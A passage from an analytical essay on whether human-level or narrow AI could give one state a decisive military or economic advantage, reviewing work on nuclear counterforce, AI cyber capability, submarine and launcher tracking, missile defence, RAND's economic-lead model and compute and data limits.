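Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set two conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The first is a very rapid leap in military capability. If progress is gradual, other states can keep up by building their own systems, or interfere before the leader finishes. The second is that the leap undermines existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

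They chose superintelligence because it is the clearest case, and they are more doubtful about human-level AI. A state might benefit from human-level AI mainly by spreading it through the economy, which takes time and does not require being first. But neither condition requires general intelligence. A narrow system that suddenly revealed the position of every Russian and Chinese nuclear weapon could satisfy both.

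*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides possible AI-enabled superweapons into two groups by whether they leave nuclear deterrence intact. The first group includes next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure. These could give a state "subnuclear dominance", which lets it project power widely and subdue adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still work. The second group includes systems that locate submarines and mobile launchers, or that shoot down a retaliatory strike. These could give a state a "strategic monopoly", which upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to its will.

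Only a strategic monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Subnuclear dominance would still be very useful against the many countries without nuclear weapons. Against a country that has them, the leader could probably not fully use its superweapon, because a government that has lost its power grid and water supply may decide its survival is at stake and respond with nuclear weapons.

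A disarming strike is an AND gate, like those in the fault trees above, because its parts must all succeed. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things the attacker must do: prevent the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, stop any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. World domination also involves more than one rival. Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, defines DSA in this context as the ability to incapacitate all other states' arsenals simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage.

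An attack would have to be extremely accurate to eliminate a rival's nuclear forces. Suppose a rival has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is only about 33%. The chance that at least one submarine survives is 10%, and according to Winter-Levy a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

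Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. Most academic theorists think destroying 90% of it achieves nothing useful, since the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The disagreement is as much about politics as technology. A less capable AI might be enough if the attacker's leader would accept the loss of a few cities, or thought the victim would not dare to fire its last missiles.

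### Cyber operations

Cyber operations need the least new hardware of any candidate capability. The attacker needs computing power and a way into the target's networks, and narrow AI can plausibly supply much of the skill. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told US senators that human-level AI might make a "splendid first cyber strike" possible (The Washington Times, 2025). However, the strike he described would prevent the victim from retaliating by cyber means. To disable a nuclear deterrent, the attacker would have to stop the launch order from reaching any surviving weapon.

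Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, gives some idea of what a sudden leap in one field looks like. It is a general-purpose language model but drew attention for its hacking ability, and Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

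Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they looked at results from an earlier version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

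The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious recorded vulnerabilities exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic's programme for these organisations included up to $100 million in model credits, so they may have found more mainly because they searched more. When Mythos examined curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, it found one minor flaw and reported four more that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos probably has an advantage here because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

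The British government's AI Security Institute ran a more realistic test, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It simulated an attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos initially failed to complete a second simulation, involving industrial systems, but Epoch AI reports that it later succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. At the time, no other model had completed that simulation.

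These results are impressive and came without superintelligence, but they are still a long way from a decisive strategic advantage. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. A nuclear command network is likely to be among a country's best defended. The model is also only seven months ahead of the trend, so if the trend continues, ordinary progress will reach the same level in seven months. Meanwhile, defenders can use the same model to find and patch their own flaws.

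Even a much better hacker would face obstacles beyond software when attacking a rival's nuclear command system. The American system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some nuclear powers have command bunkers 700 metres underground. States use redundant networks with different software and frequencies, and parts of these networks may not be digital. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that AI has no reliable way around an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. An insider might carry malware across, but the attacker would need insiders in many places at once.

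Retaliation could follow even if the attacker silenced the rival's government. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain orders to fire if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. The attacker also cannot rehearse the operation on the rival's real network, because a detected intrusion could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

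Winter-Levy nevertheless considers cyber operations the most uncertain part of the problem and the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command. Such operations might delay a response long enough for other weapons to destroy the rival's missiles. A leap in cyber capability alone could therefore matter a lot, but only to an attacker who already knew where the missiles were.

### Finding and tracking nuclear forces

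Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. An AI could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and detectors that pick up the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, but it would still need those sensors. Winter-Levy thinks that making submarines detectable in even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, which have limited endurance and trouble communicating without revealing their positions.

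In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years, mainly because he thinks new technologies help the defender more than the attacker. China and Russia operate their submarines close to home, where they can protect them with aircraft, mines, attack submarines and fixed sensors. Sensors are also much easier to install and maintain there than in waters near a distant enemy. The United States would have to hunt these submarines with its own attack submarines, but it had only 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, and a war would create many other uses for them.

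A separate review, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), reached a similar result. It examined the technologies that people expect to expose submarines and found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar could improve detection. Sanchez calls these advances evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Pimpale is much more optimistic about the attacker's chances. Radar satellites can detect the surface wake of a moving submarine under certain conditions, and in clear weather laser satellites might find even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones could then follow it. Sanchez's conclusion seems better supported for current technology, since Pimpale's plan relies on favourable conditions and a large fleet that nobody has built. It is less reliable as a forecast for several decades, because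 AI might change how fast the technology develops.

The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s is a partial precedent for a breakthrough. The Navy was at times quite good at this, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Scientists and sailors achieved this without AI. Even then, the United States never came close to being able to destroy every Soviet nuclear weapon.

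Mobile launchers look more vulnerable, and narrow AI could help considerably in finding them. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. An image-recognition system could narrow the area where a launcher might be, reducing the number of warheads needed to hit it. The attacker would still want more satellites to keep the launchers in view, and missiles fast enough to arrive before the launchers moved.

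A defender can protect its mobile missiles cheaply by covering roads with netting, building decoys, driving at night or under cloud, and driving faster. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* finds that simple operational measures are enough to protect these missiles today and that technical countermeasures could keep them safe into the near future. AI may also improve these measures. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could be a "fog of war machine", making deception more effective and helping deterrence survive. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase for a weapon that might weaken deterrence by confusing the victim. Geist's version seems more relevant to a disarming strike, because the attacker has to be right about every target.

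### Missile defence

A defence against a large nuclear attack has to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish warheads from decoys and destroy the warheads, all in under 30 minutes. AI could help with the tracking and perhaps with designing lighter interceptors. None of this obviously requires superintelligence, but the hardware is the obstacle. Winter-Levy cites possible American spending of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

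Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defence. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The attacker can then overwhelm any defence by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missile prices stayed the same, the defender could win by buying more interceptors. Pimpale proposes putting tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States considered in the 1980s and dropped because of the cost.

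This example requires a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale predicts only that AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, before counting any cheap decoys.

Even the tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. Pimpale examines two rocket companies that spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration and sales. If AI eliminated all of these costs, the companies' total costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. For a tenfold saving, the remaining costs, which include materials and technicians' wages, would also have to fall by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale partly answers this by pointing out that component prices include a lot of other firms' engineering. A satellite's star tracker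 can cost over $100,000 when its physical parts are worth a few thousand. Big savings are therefore possible, but only if costs fall throughout the supply chain.

Even a working missile shield would not end the threat. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a state could try to smuggle bombs into an enemy's territory. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon cites these other delivery methods among his reasons for thinking that human-level AI will provide neither a perfect defence nor a reliable first strike.

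### Drones and mass persuasion

Among limited military capabilities, autonomous drones seem the most likely to work with AI well short of superintelligence. A swarm needs quick reactions and coordination, and Weisiger expects many of the benefits of AI's speed to arrive well before human-level AI. Swarms also need factories to replace losses, because drones do not last long in a major war. The side that replaces its drones faster may win even with slightly worse software.

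Defeating a rival's conventional forces would not by itself remove its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. To prevent a second strike, drones would have to reach silos, submarines and hidden launchers before anyone could fire. A drone army that only defeated the rival's troops and marched on its capital would create the very situation in which the rival's leaders might use nuclear weapons.

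Mass persuasion might avoid this problem, since it need not involve any attack. A first mover could try to convince a rival's leaders to submit, its officers to disobey, or its citizens to install a friendlier government. Human-level AI could supply enormous numbers of tireless persuaders, which would need only computers to run on and channels to reach people.

Weisiger doubts that any wording could persuade policymakers, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. A message may even harden their resistance if they suspect it is a foreign AI's propaganda. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of a perfect message, but a skilled persuader would also use money, friendships and existing grievances, and might change what people believe their interests to be. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 with thousands of nuclear weapons intact, so a second-strike capability does not protect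 a state from its own citizens and officials. But no foreign power planned or controlled that collapse, and Russia kept the weapons.

Fearon takes the danger of mass subversion seriously, although he worries mainly about individuals and small groups that could use AI to damage social cohesion. Damaging a society is much easier than making it obey. A nuclear-armed country in political chaos might also be more dangerous to the first mover than a stable one.

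### Why a cleverer army can still lose

Weisiger argues more broadly that armies facing a capable enemy learn to be unpredictable, which limits what even a perfect intelligence can gain by outguessing them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, even the best player will on average win only a third of the rounds and lose another third against an opponent who picks each option at random a third of the time.

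Germany took a similar gamble when it invaded France in 1940. Its success depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If they had realized sooner that it was coming through the Ardennes and sent more forces there, they might have encircled the German army. Weisiger thinks an AI could have identified the best gamble available but not made it any less risky. The AI might also have blind spots, as current models do, and a determined enemy would look for them.

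An attacker using AI would also face friction, the accumulated losses, delays and mistakes that separate a plan from its execution. Attacking dispersed troops with good defences leads to heavy losses even along the best possible route. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple netting. AI would strengthen defensive positions too. Weisiger concludes that the first country to use human-level AI in its armed forces would gain a real but limited advantage.

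An important weakness of the comparison with a game is that it treats the options and their consequences as fixed, while new technology can change both. For example, hiding at random works very well for a submarine, but only until the enemy can detect it through the water. Weisiger's examples are convincing evidence about generalship, but weaker evidence about a country that gets several generations of new weapons before its rival gets one.

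### Whether a large enough gap in speed changes the answer

According to Winter-Levy, much of this dispute depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. If it does, a previously safe deterrent becomes temporarily vulnerable. The sceptics' historical evidence comes mostly from conflicts in which both sides did research at human speed, so it may not apply when only one side is limited to that speed.

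Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, which would produce a century's worth of advances in the following decade. Before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines was first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years ahead of where it would otherwise have been when that submarine retired. A large enough workforce of human-level AIs might in principle achieve this speedup, provided that the research does not depend too heavily on slow experiments at sea.

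Faster planning could also help. AI might coordinate strikes on thousands of targets, test each plan in simulation and revise it as new information arrived. Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles with small warheads could cut deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

These arguments show that the sceptics should be less confident as the gap grows, but they do less to show that a limited capability can produce a big enough gap. The capabilities that can improve suddenly are mostly software, such as hacking and image analysis, and these leave much of a rival's arsenal in place. Ocean surveillance and missile defence might do more, but they require satellites, drones and interceptors that take years to build in full view of the rival. Katzke and Futerman's two conditions are therefore hard to meet together. The defender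 can also buy netting, build decoys or put more missiles on trucks without equally good AI.

The main exception is a secret improvement in how the leader analyses information it already has. Rivals could see new satellites, but they might not notice that an AI had learned to find missile launchers in images from existing ones. If the leader combined this ability with a cyberattack that delayed a rival's response, it could attack with missiles it already owned. This is probably the most plausible military route to a decisive strategic advantage without superintelligence, but it still offers no good way to deal with submarines.

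Such a capability would also be very hard to trust. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Nobody could test the full strike in advance, and only an attack would reveal whether the system had missed a submarine. A leader who was wrongly convinced could start a nuclear war without being close to a decisive advantage.

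## Whether many human-level AIs could bring economic dominance

A leader that cannot safely disarm its rivals might still outgrow them economically. Human-level AI can do paid work and its owner can copy it, so a country with enough computers could multiply its workforce in years rather than generations. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) points out that an AI can run around the clock, working about 4.2 times as many hours as someone on a 40-hour week. Ten million such AIs could therefore do the work of about 42 million people, even if they were no faster or smarter than the people they replaced.

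J Storrs Hall's collective takeoff, which Sotala describes, goes much further, with AI growing from 30,000 to about 5 billion human equivalents in a decade. That is roughly 17 doublings, one every seven months, and would leave AIs doing more work than everyone now employed. Hall argues that an AI would do better to specialise and trade than to work on its own design, because the rest of the economy would be improving such designs too. His scenario therefore does not depend on one AI pulling ahead by redesigning itself.

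Cheaper computing could supply only a small part of this growth. Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement*, an account of a 2009 workshop, predicts that once human-level AI exists, the cost of its work will start to fall at the rate of Moore's law. If costs halve every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as many workers after ten years. Hall's scenario needs about 167,000 times as many, so better software and higher spending would have to provide the remaining factor of about 5,000.

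Others expect similar numbers without giving a schedule. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman describes going from millions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to "billions and trillions" in AI form. He would be surprised if so large a change did not transform society, as the Industrial Revolution did.

### Whether such a workforce is already a superintelligence

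A workforce equivalent to 30,000 people is the size of one large company's staff and clearly falls short of Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Five billion working together would probably qualify, because human society, the largest cognitive system today, has fewer workers. The leader would have built a superintelligence at some point during the 17 doublings between these sizes, without making any single worker smarter.

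The point at which many human-level AIs count as a single intelligence depends on how they coordinate as well as how many there are. Hall's AIs trade with each other as people do in a market, and few would call the world economy a single intelligence. Identical copies of an AI following one company's plan fit that description better.

A leader with billions of human-level AIs could therefore claim to have stopped short of superintelligence only in the sense that humans could understand each individual system. That has some value, since a person could still check one worker's output. But if each human supervisor could oversee a thousand AIs, 5 billion of them would need 5 million supervisors. The claim is much stronger for a leader that needs only a few million AI workers, so it matters how big an economic lead has to be for dominance.

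### From a faster growth rate to a large lead

Suppose two economies start out equal, and AI labour raises one country's growth rate to 10% a year while the other grows at 5%. The ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year, so the leader is twice as large after about 15 years. If the leader grows at 30% instead, this takes just over three years. To become a hundred times larger, the leader needs about 99 years at 10% growth and 22 at 30%.

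Under more modest growth forecasts, an economic lead would build slowly. A separate RAND growth model, covering 2025 to 2045, suggests that adopting AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. With that advantage over a rival growing at 5% a year, an economy would take nearly 20 years to build a twofold lead.

These calculations keep the difference in growth rates constant. To dominate, a leader needs that difference to widen, and the RAND report examines when that would happen.

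### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

Whether a lead counts as a decisive economic advantage (DEA) depends on if it is growing or shrinking, not on its size. A country that is far ahead does not have a DEA if its lead is shrinking.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. T is the leader's advantage in technology quality, D its advantage in deployment (how much AI labour is actually at work), H its advantage in AI hardware, and Y its advantage in income per person. Each is a logarithm, so 0 means equality, 0.69 a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. In slightly simplified notation, the gaps change as follows:

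dT/dt = φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

dD/dt = ξ + λ₂D + ρT − τ × max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + λ₃H + μY

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts for a few months or years and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks if nothing else affects it. When λ₁ is negative, the technology gap shrinks because the follower copies the leader. A value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. When λ₁ is positive, the gap grows because better AI speeds up AI research, as in an intelligence explosion.

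The other terms connect the gaps. β measures how much the leader learns from deploying AI, ρ how much deployment grows as AI improves, and μ how much extra income goes into hardware. τ slows deployment when it outpaces the available hardware. Better AI can lead to more deployment, which brings more learning and income, and the income pays for more hardware and further deployment.

Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines:

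Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D)

Here K is the leader's advantage in capital per person, and H replaces D if hardware is the limit. If investors respond quickly, K rises to match T + D, and the leader gets the full benefit of its technology at once. If they respond slowly, the income gap takes longer to open. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment cannot make a widening technology gap shrink.

Once the head start has faded, and if there is enough hardware, the lead shrinks only when both of these conditions hold:

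λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is also 0.04. Equal gaps in technology and deployment then widen each other by as much as the follower's copying narrows them, so the lead stays constant. The lead grows if β and ρ are both 0.3 and shrinks if they are both 0.1. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and even a small initial lead is enough to start it.

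A hardware shortage slows the flywheel, but the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. With fast investment and a negative λ₁, the lead then grows if

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

Suppose λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2. At Sytsma's highest value for μ, 0.1, the leader spends an extra 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, and any learning effect (β) above 0.2 is enough. At 5% of GDP, β has to exceed 0.6. Below about 3.3%, even the strongest learning effect Sytsma considers (β = 1) is too weak. Global spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was at an annual rate of about $410 billion, or roughly 0.4% of world output. In this example, a leader without self-improving AI would need to invest about eight times that share of its own GDP.

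### The simulations

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The simulation covered eight scenarios, combining a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months with either fast or slow investment. It had 4,000 runs in total, each covering 20 years. β and ρ could take any value from 0 to 1 and λ₁ any value from −0.30 to 0.50, all equally likely. One AI worker could be worth between 1 and 16 people. At the top of the range, a two-year head start multiplied the leader's advantage in a given area by about seven.

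Averaged over the eight combinations, the lead shrank in about 21% of runs, was growing but had not reached a hundredfold income gap by year 20 in 28%, and had reached that gap in 51%. The share with a hundredfold gap ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast investment. A longer head start had little effect on whether the lead grew but a large effect on its eventual size.

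Sytsma counts the middle 28% of runs as DEAs because the gap was still widening. But after 20 years, the leaders in those runs were on average only about 30% richer than the followers. It is odd to call that lead decisive, since the follower still has plenty of time for its luck or policies to change.

The results differ greatly depending on whether AI research speeds itself up. Given the range for λ₁, it should do so in about five-eighths of the runs, and those runs provide the estimates in the table's first row. The median times come from Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

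| | AI research speeds itself up (λ₁ > 0) | It does not (λ₁ < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number of runs | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Runs that reach a hundredfold gap | 1,942 | 82 |
| Share of runs that reach it | 78% | 5% |
| Median time to reach it | 10 years | 14.5 years |
| Share of these gaps that strong denial prevents | 12% | 93% |

Of the 82 extreme leads without self-improving AI, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware and 2 from the development flywheel alone. The flywheel usually runs short of hardware and then needs reinvestment to keep going.

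The last row refers to what Sytsma calls "full-stack denial", a policy that begins once the leader is five times richer. It restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. A milder policy, which limits adoption of the leader's AI in other countries, prevented 19% of the extreme gaps without self-improving AI and under 1% of those with it. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. But the simulations don't show how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such restrictions. It would need to control something the leader could not easily replace.

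Sytsma attributes 96% of the hundredfold gaps to runs with an intelligence explosion. This probably exaggerates the role of self-improvement, because a run counts as having an intelligence explosion if λ₁ is even slightly above zero, and learning and reinvestment can also contribute to those leads. Still, the difference between 78% and 5% is large. By the table's estimates, more than half of the runs without self-improving AI ended with the lead shrinking.

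Self-improving research does not have to produce superintelligence. T measures how productive labour is, so a leader might raise it by using AI researchers to make human-level AI cheaper or more reliable rather than smarter. A developer probably could not limit an intelligence explosion to these improvements for long, since much of the same research would also make AI smarter.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

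The most important assumption is the range for λ₁. Sytsma's upper limit starts from an estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Automated research might make this four times as fast, an increase of three times the original rate. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress matters for overall technology quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up despite copying. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. If the leader kept only a twentieth of the speed-up, the result would be about 0.1.

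The ranges for β and ρ have even less evidence behind them, as Sytsma says these effects have no empirical precedent. Their midpoints multiply to 0.25, while λ₁λ₂ can reach only about 0.11 without self-improving AI, so the choice of ranges already favours a growing lead, at least while hardware is plentiful. The 51% therefore reflects these ranges and is not the probability that a real leader would become a hundred times richer. Sytsma likewise warns against reading the results as forecasts.

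In the model, the technology gap also has no upper limit. With λ₁ at 0.5, the logarithm of the gap doubles every 1.4 years, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold in just over four years. Sytsma accepts that if a larger gap made copying easier, a runaway lead would level off at some very large but finite size.

Another assumption is that AI can replace people in every job. A DEA is still possible when an appendix relaxes this assumption, although extra AI workers add less to income while people remain important to production. This matters for current models because their abilities are very uneven. If AI can do nine-tenths of a job, the employer still needs somebody for the rest, so the number of available people may limit output however many copies the leader runs.

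The simulations leave out allies, military responses and AIs that disobey their owners. Changing some other assumptions has little effect on the results. Reducing capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the proportion of DEAs by less than one percentage point, and lowering the threshold from a hundredfold gap to a fiftyfold one changes it by about one percentage point.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

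Tom Davidson starts from the size of an economy rather than its technological lead in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AI and robots that can do all human work, it could, and the new workers would produce still more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

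Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y is now a country's total output, Y₀ is its starting size and k sets the pace. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, and k is 1/1,200. After 10 years they have reached 120 and 60, and after 15 years 240 and 80. After 19 years they stand at 1,200 and about 109, so the ratio has risen from 1.5 to 11 although both countries follow the same rule. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 20, so no real economy could follow it to the end. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect human-level AI to speed up growth very much.

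The argument is harder to make once countries trade, because a group of trading partners grows more like a single economy. If the other countries traded with each other, a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Multiplying the American share by eight would give 200%, so the estimate presumably refers to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

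No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output to a third of its previous level. Davidson thinks a leader might accept this if its economy were doubling at least once a year, or might avoid the shock by separating gradually. If the leader is a coalition, its members might worry about being excluded later. If 51 of 100 equal members can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them, and a single country would not have this problem.

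Davidson most doubts that a leader could stop its technology from spreading. AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Competing American companies would sell their AI's services to German manufacturers, for example, who would then build the new robots in their own factories. Much of the resulting growth would happen in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made its own companies and citizens richer. Davidson thinks such an effort is most likely from an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian states, or from a small group that had seized power in a coup.

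A single company would be better coordinated but would start with much less capital. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion, and a competitor will catch up in nine months. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in those nine months. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year soon after human-level AI, and at that pace the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world. A later note calls the scenario more plausible, but only because it considers AI that has already been through a software intelligence explosion.

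One LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is more confident, and thinks that even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, because AI researchers would leak fewer secrets than human ones. But this argument assumes that the AI researchers are superintelligent and that nobody attacks the country. If AI stays at human level, the case for economic dominance is much stronger for a large country or alliance than for a company or small state.

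### When wealth becomes control

Sytsma leaves open how far a DEA would turn into military or political power, and does not claim that it would let a country coerce others. But there are reasons to expect a DEA to bring some of this power. In an OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues argue that long-run shifts in economic strength and general-purpose technology have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, for example, began as an aid to commercial navigation and later let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

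The country with the best AI may not gain the most wealth. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* gives equal weight to a country's labour market, public finances, financial markets and readiness for change. Sytsma suggests in *Decisive Economic Advantage* that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as human-level AI develops.

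Nuclear weapons further limit what wealth can achieve. North Korea can hold out against opponents whose economies are a thousand times larger because a deterrent does not require it to match their spending. That gap is already ten times the ratio that counts as extreme in the simulations, although the comparison is loose because Sytsma's threshold concerns income per person.

A rich enough leader might eventually overcome this. If its economy were a hundred times the size of its rival's, 1% of its output would equal everything the rival produced. It could then pay for the satellites, ocean sensors and interceptors that a disarming strike requires, even if AI had not made them much cheaper. But in the simulations, leads typically took ten years or more to grow that large, and a rival that saw this coming could expand its arsenal or act while its threats still worked.

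A nuclear deterrent does little to stop a competitor from growing. As Forethought observes, a country could outgrow the others without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to deter an invasion, but hardly to stop another country's economic growth. A nuclear-armed country that fell behind might keep its territory and still lose its allies, its export markets and its say over international rules. The leader could also make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first collected a large part of the rest would have far more energy than everyone still limited to Earth.

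Many human-level AIs could give the leader control of most of the world economy while a few nuclear-armed states held out, which is less than the complete domination in Bostrom's definition. The leader could put more pressure on the holdouts if their hospitals, factories and power grids came to depend on its AI, because it could then threaten to cut them off. A government that expected this could refuse the AI and stay poor, which is roughly the bargain North Korea has accepted for decades.

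## Limits that resources and technology place on the leader

A leader might stop short of superintelligence because it runs out of a resource it needs, such as chips or data. It might also want to stop short but fail to, because its AI improves faster or more broadly than it intended. More chips and data make the first problem less likely, but they also make it easier to reach superintelligence by accident.

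### What could hold a leader below superintelligence

Chips are the most obvious limit. Estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) show that the computing power behind notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI computing power now grows about 3.3-fold a year. If training grew 4.5-fold a year and the stock kept its present pace, a single run's share of the total would become nearly five times as large within five years, and that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

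The leading country has little to gain by taking chips from others. Segal estimates in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025. Acquiring all the rest would increase its total by only a third. To grow much beyond that, it has to build more computing capacity, which takes electricity, land, money and permission. After local opposition, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

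Better software can make up for some of a shortage of chips. New methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by an estimated 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the size of the models and how much of the development process the estimate covers. A leader with no new chips could still progress quickly at the high end of that range, but at the low end the shortage would soon slow it down.

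Training data may run short sooner in some fields than in others. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human experts may also struggle to demonstrate tasks to an AI that is already better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This is harder in biology, where feedback often comes from slow, noisy and expensive experiments. A leader could therefore have an AI that is far beyond any human mathematician but still short of superintelligence, because it is only roughly at human level in fields where nobody can quickly check an answer.

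Research ideas can run short too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Later improvements tend to take more work. AI systems doing research could supply that work, but they might still reach the limits of present-day chips or neural networks. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that such a ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence.

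### Dividing a fixed stock of computing power

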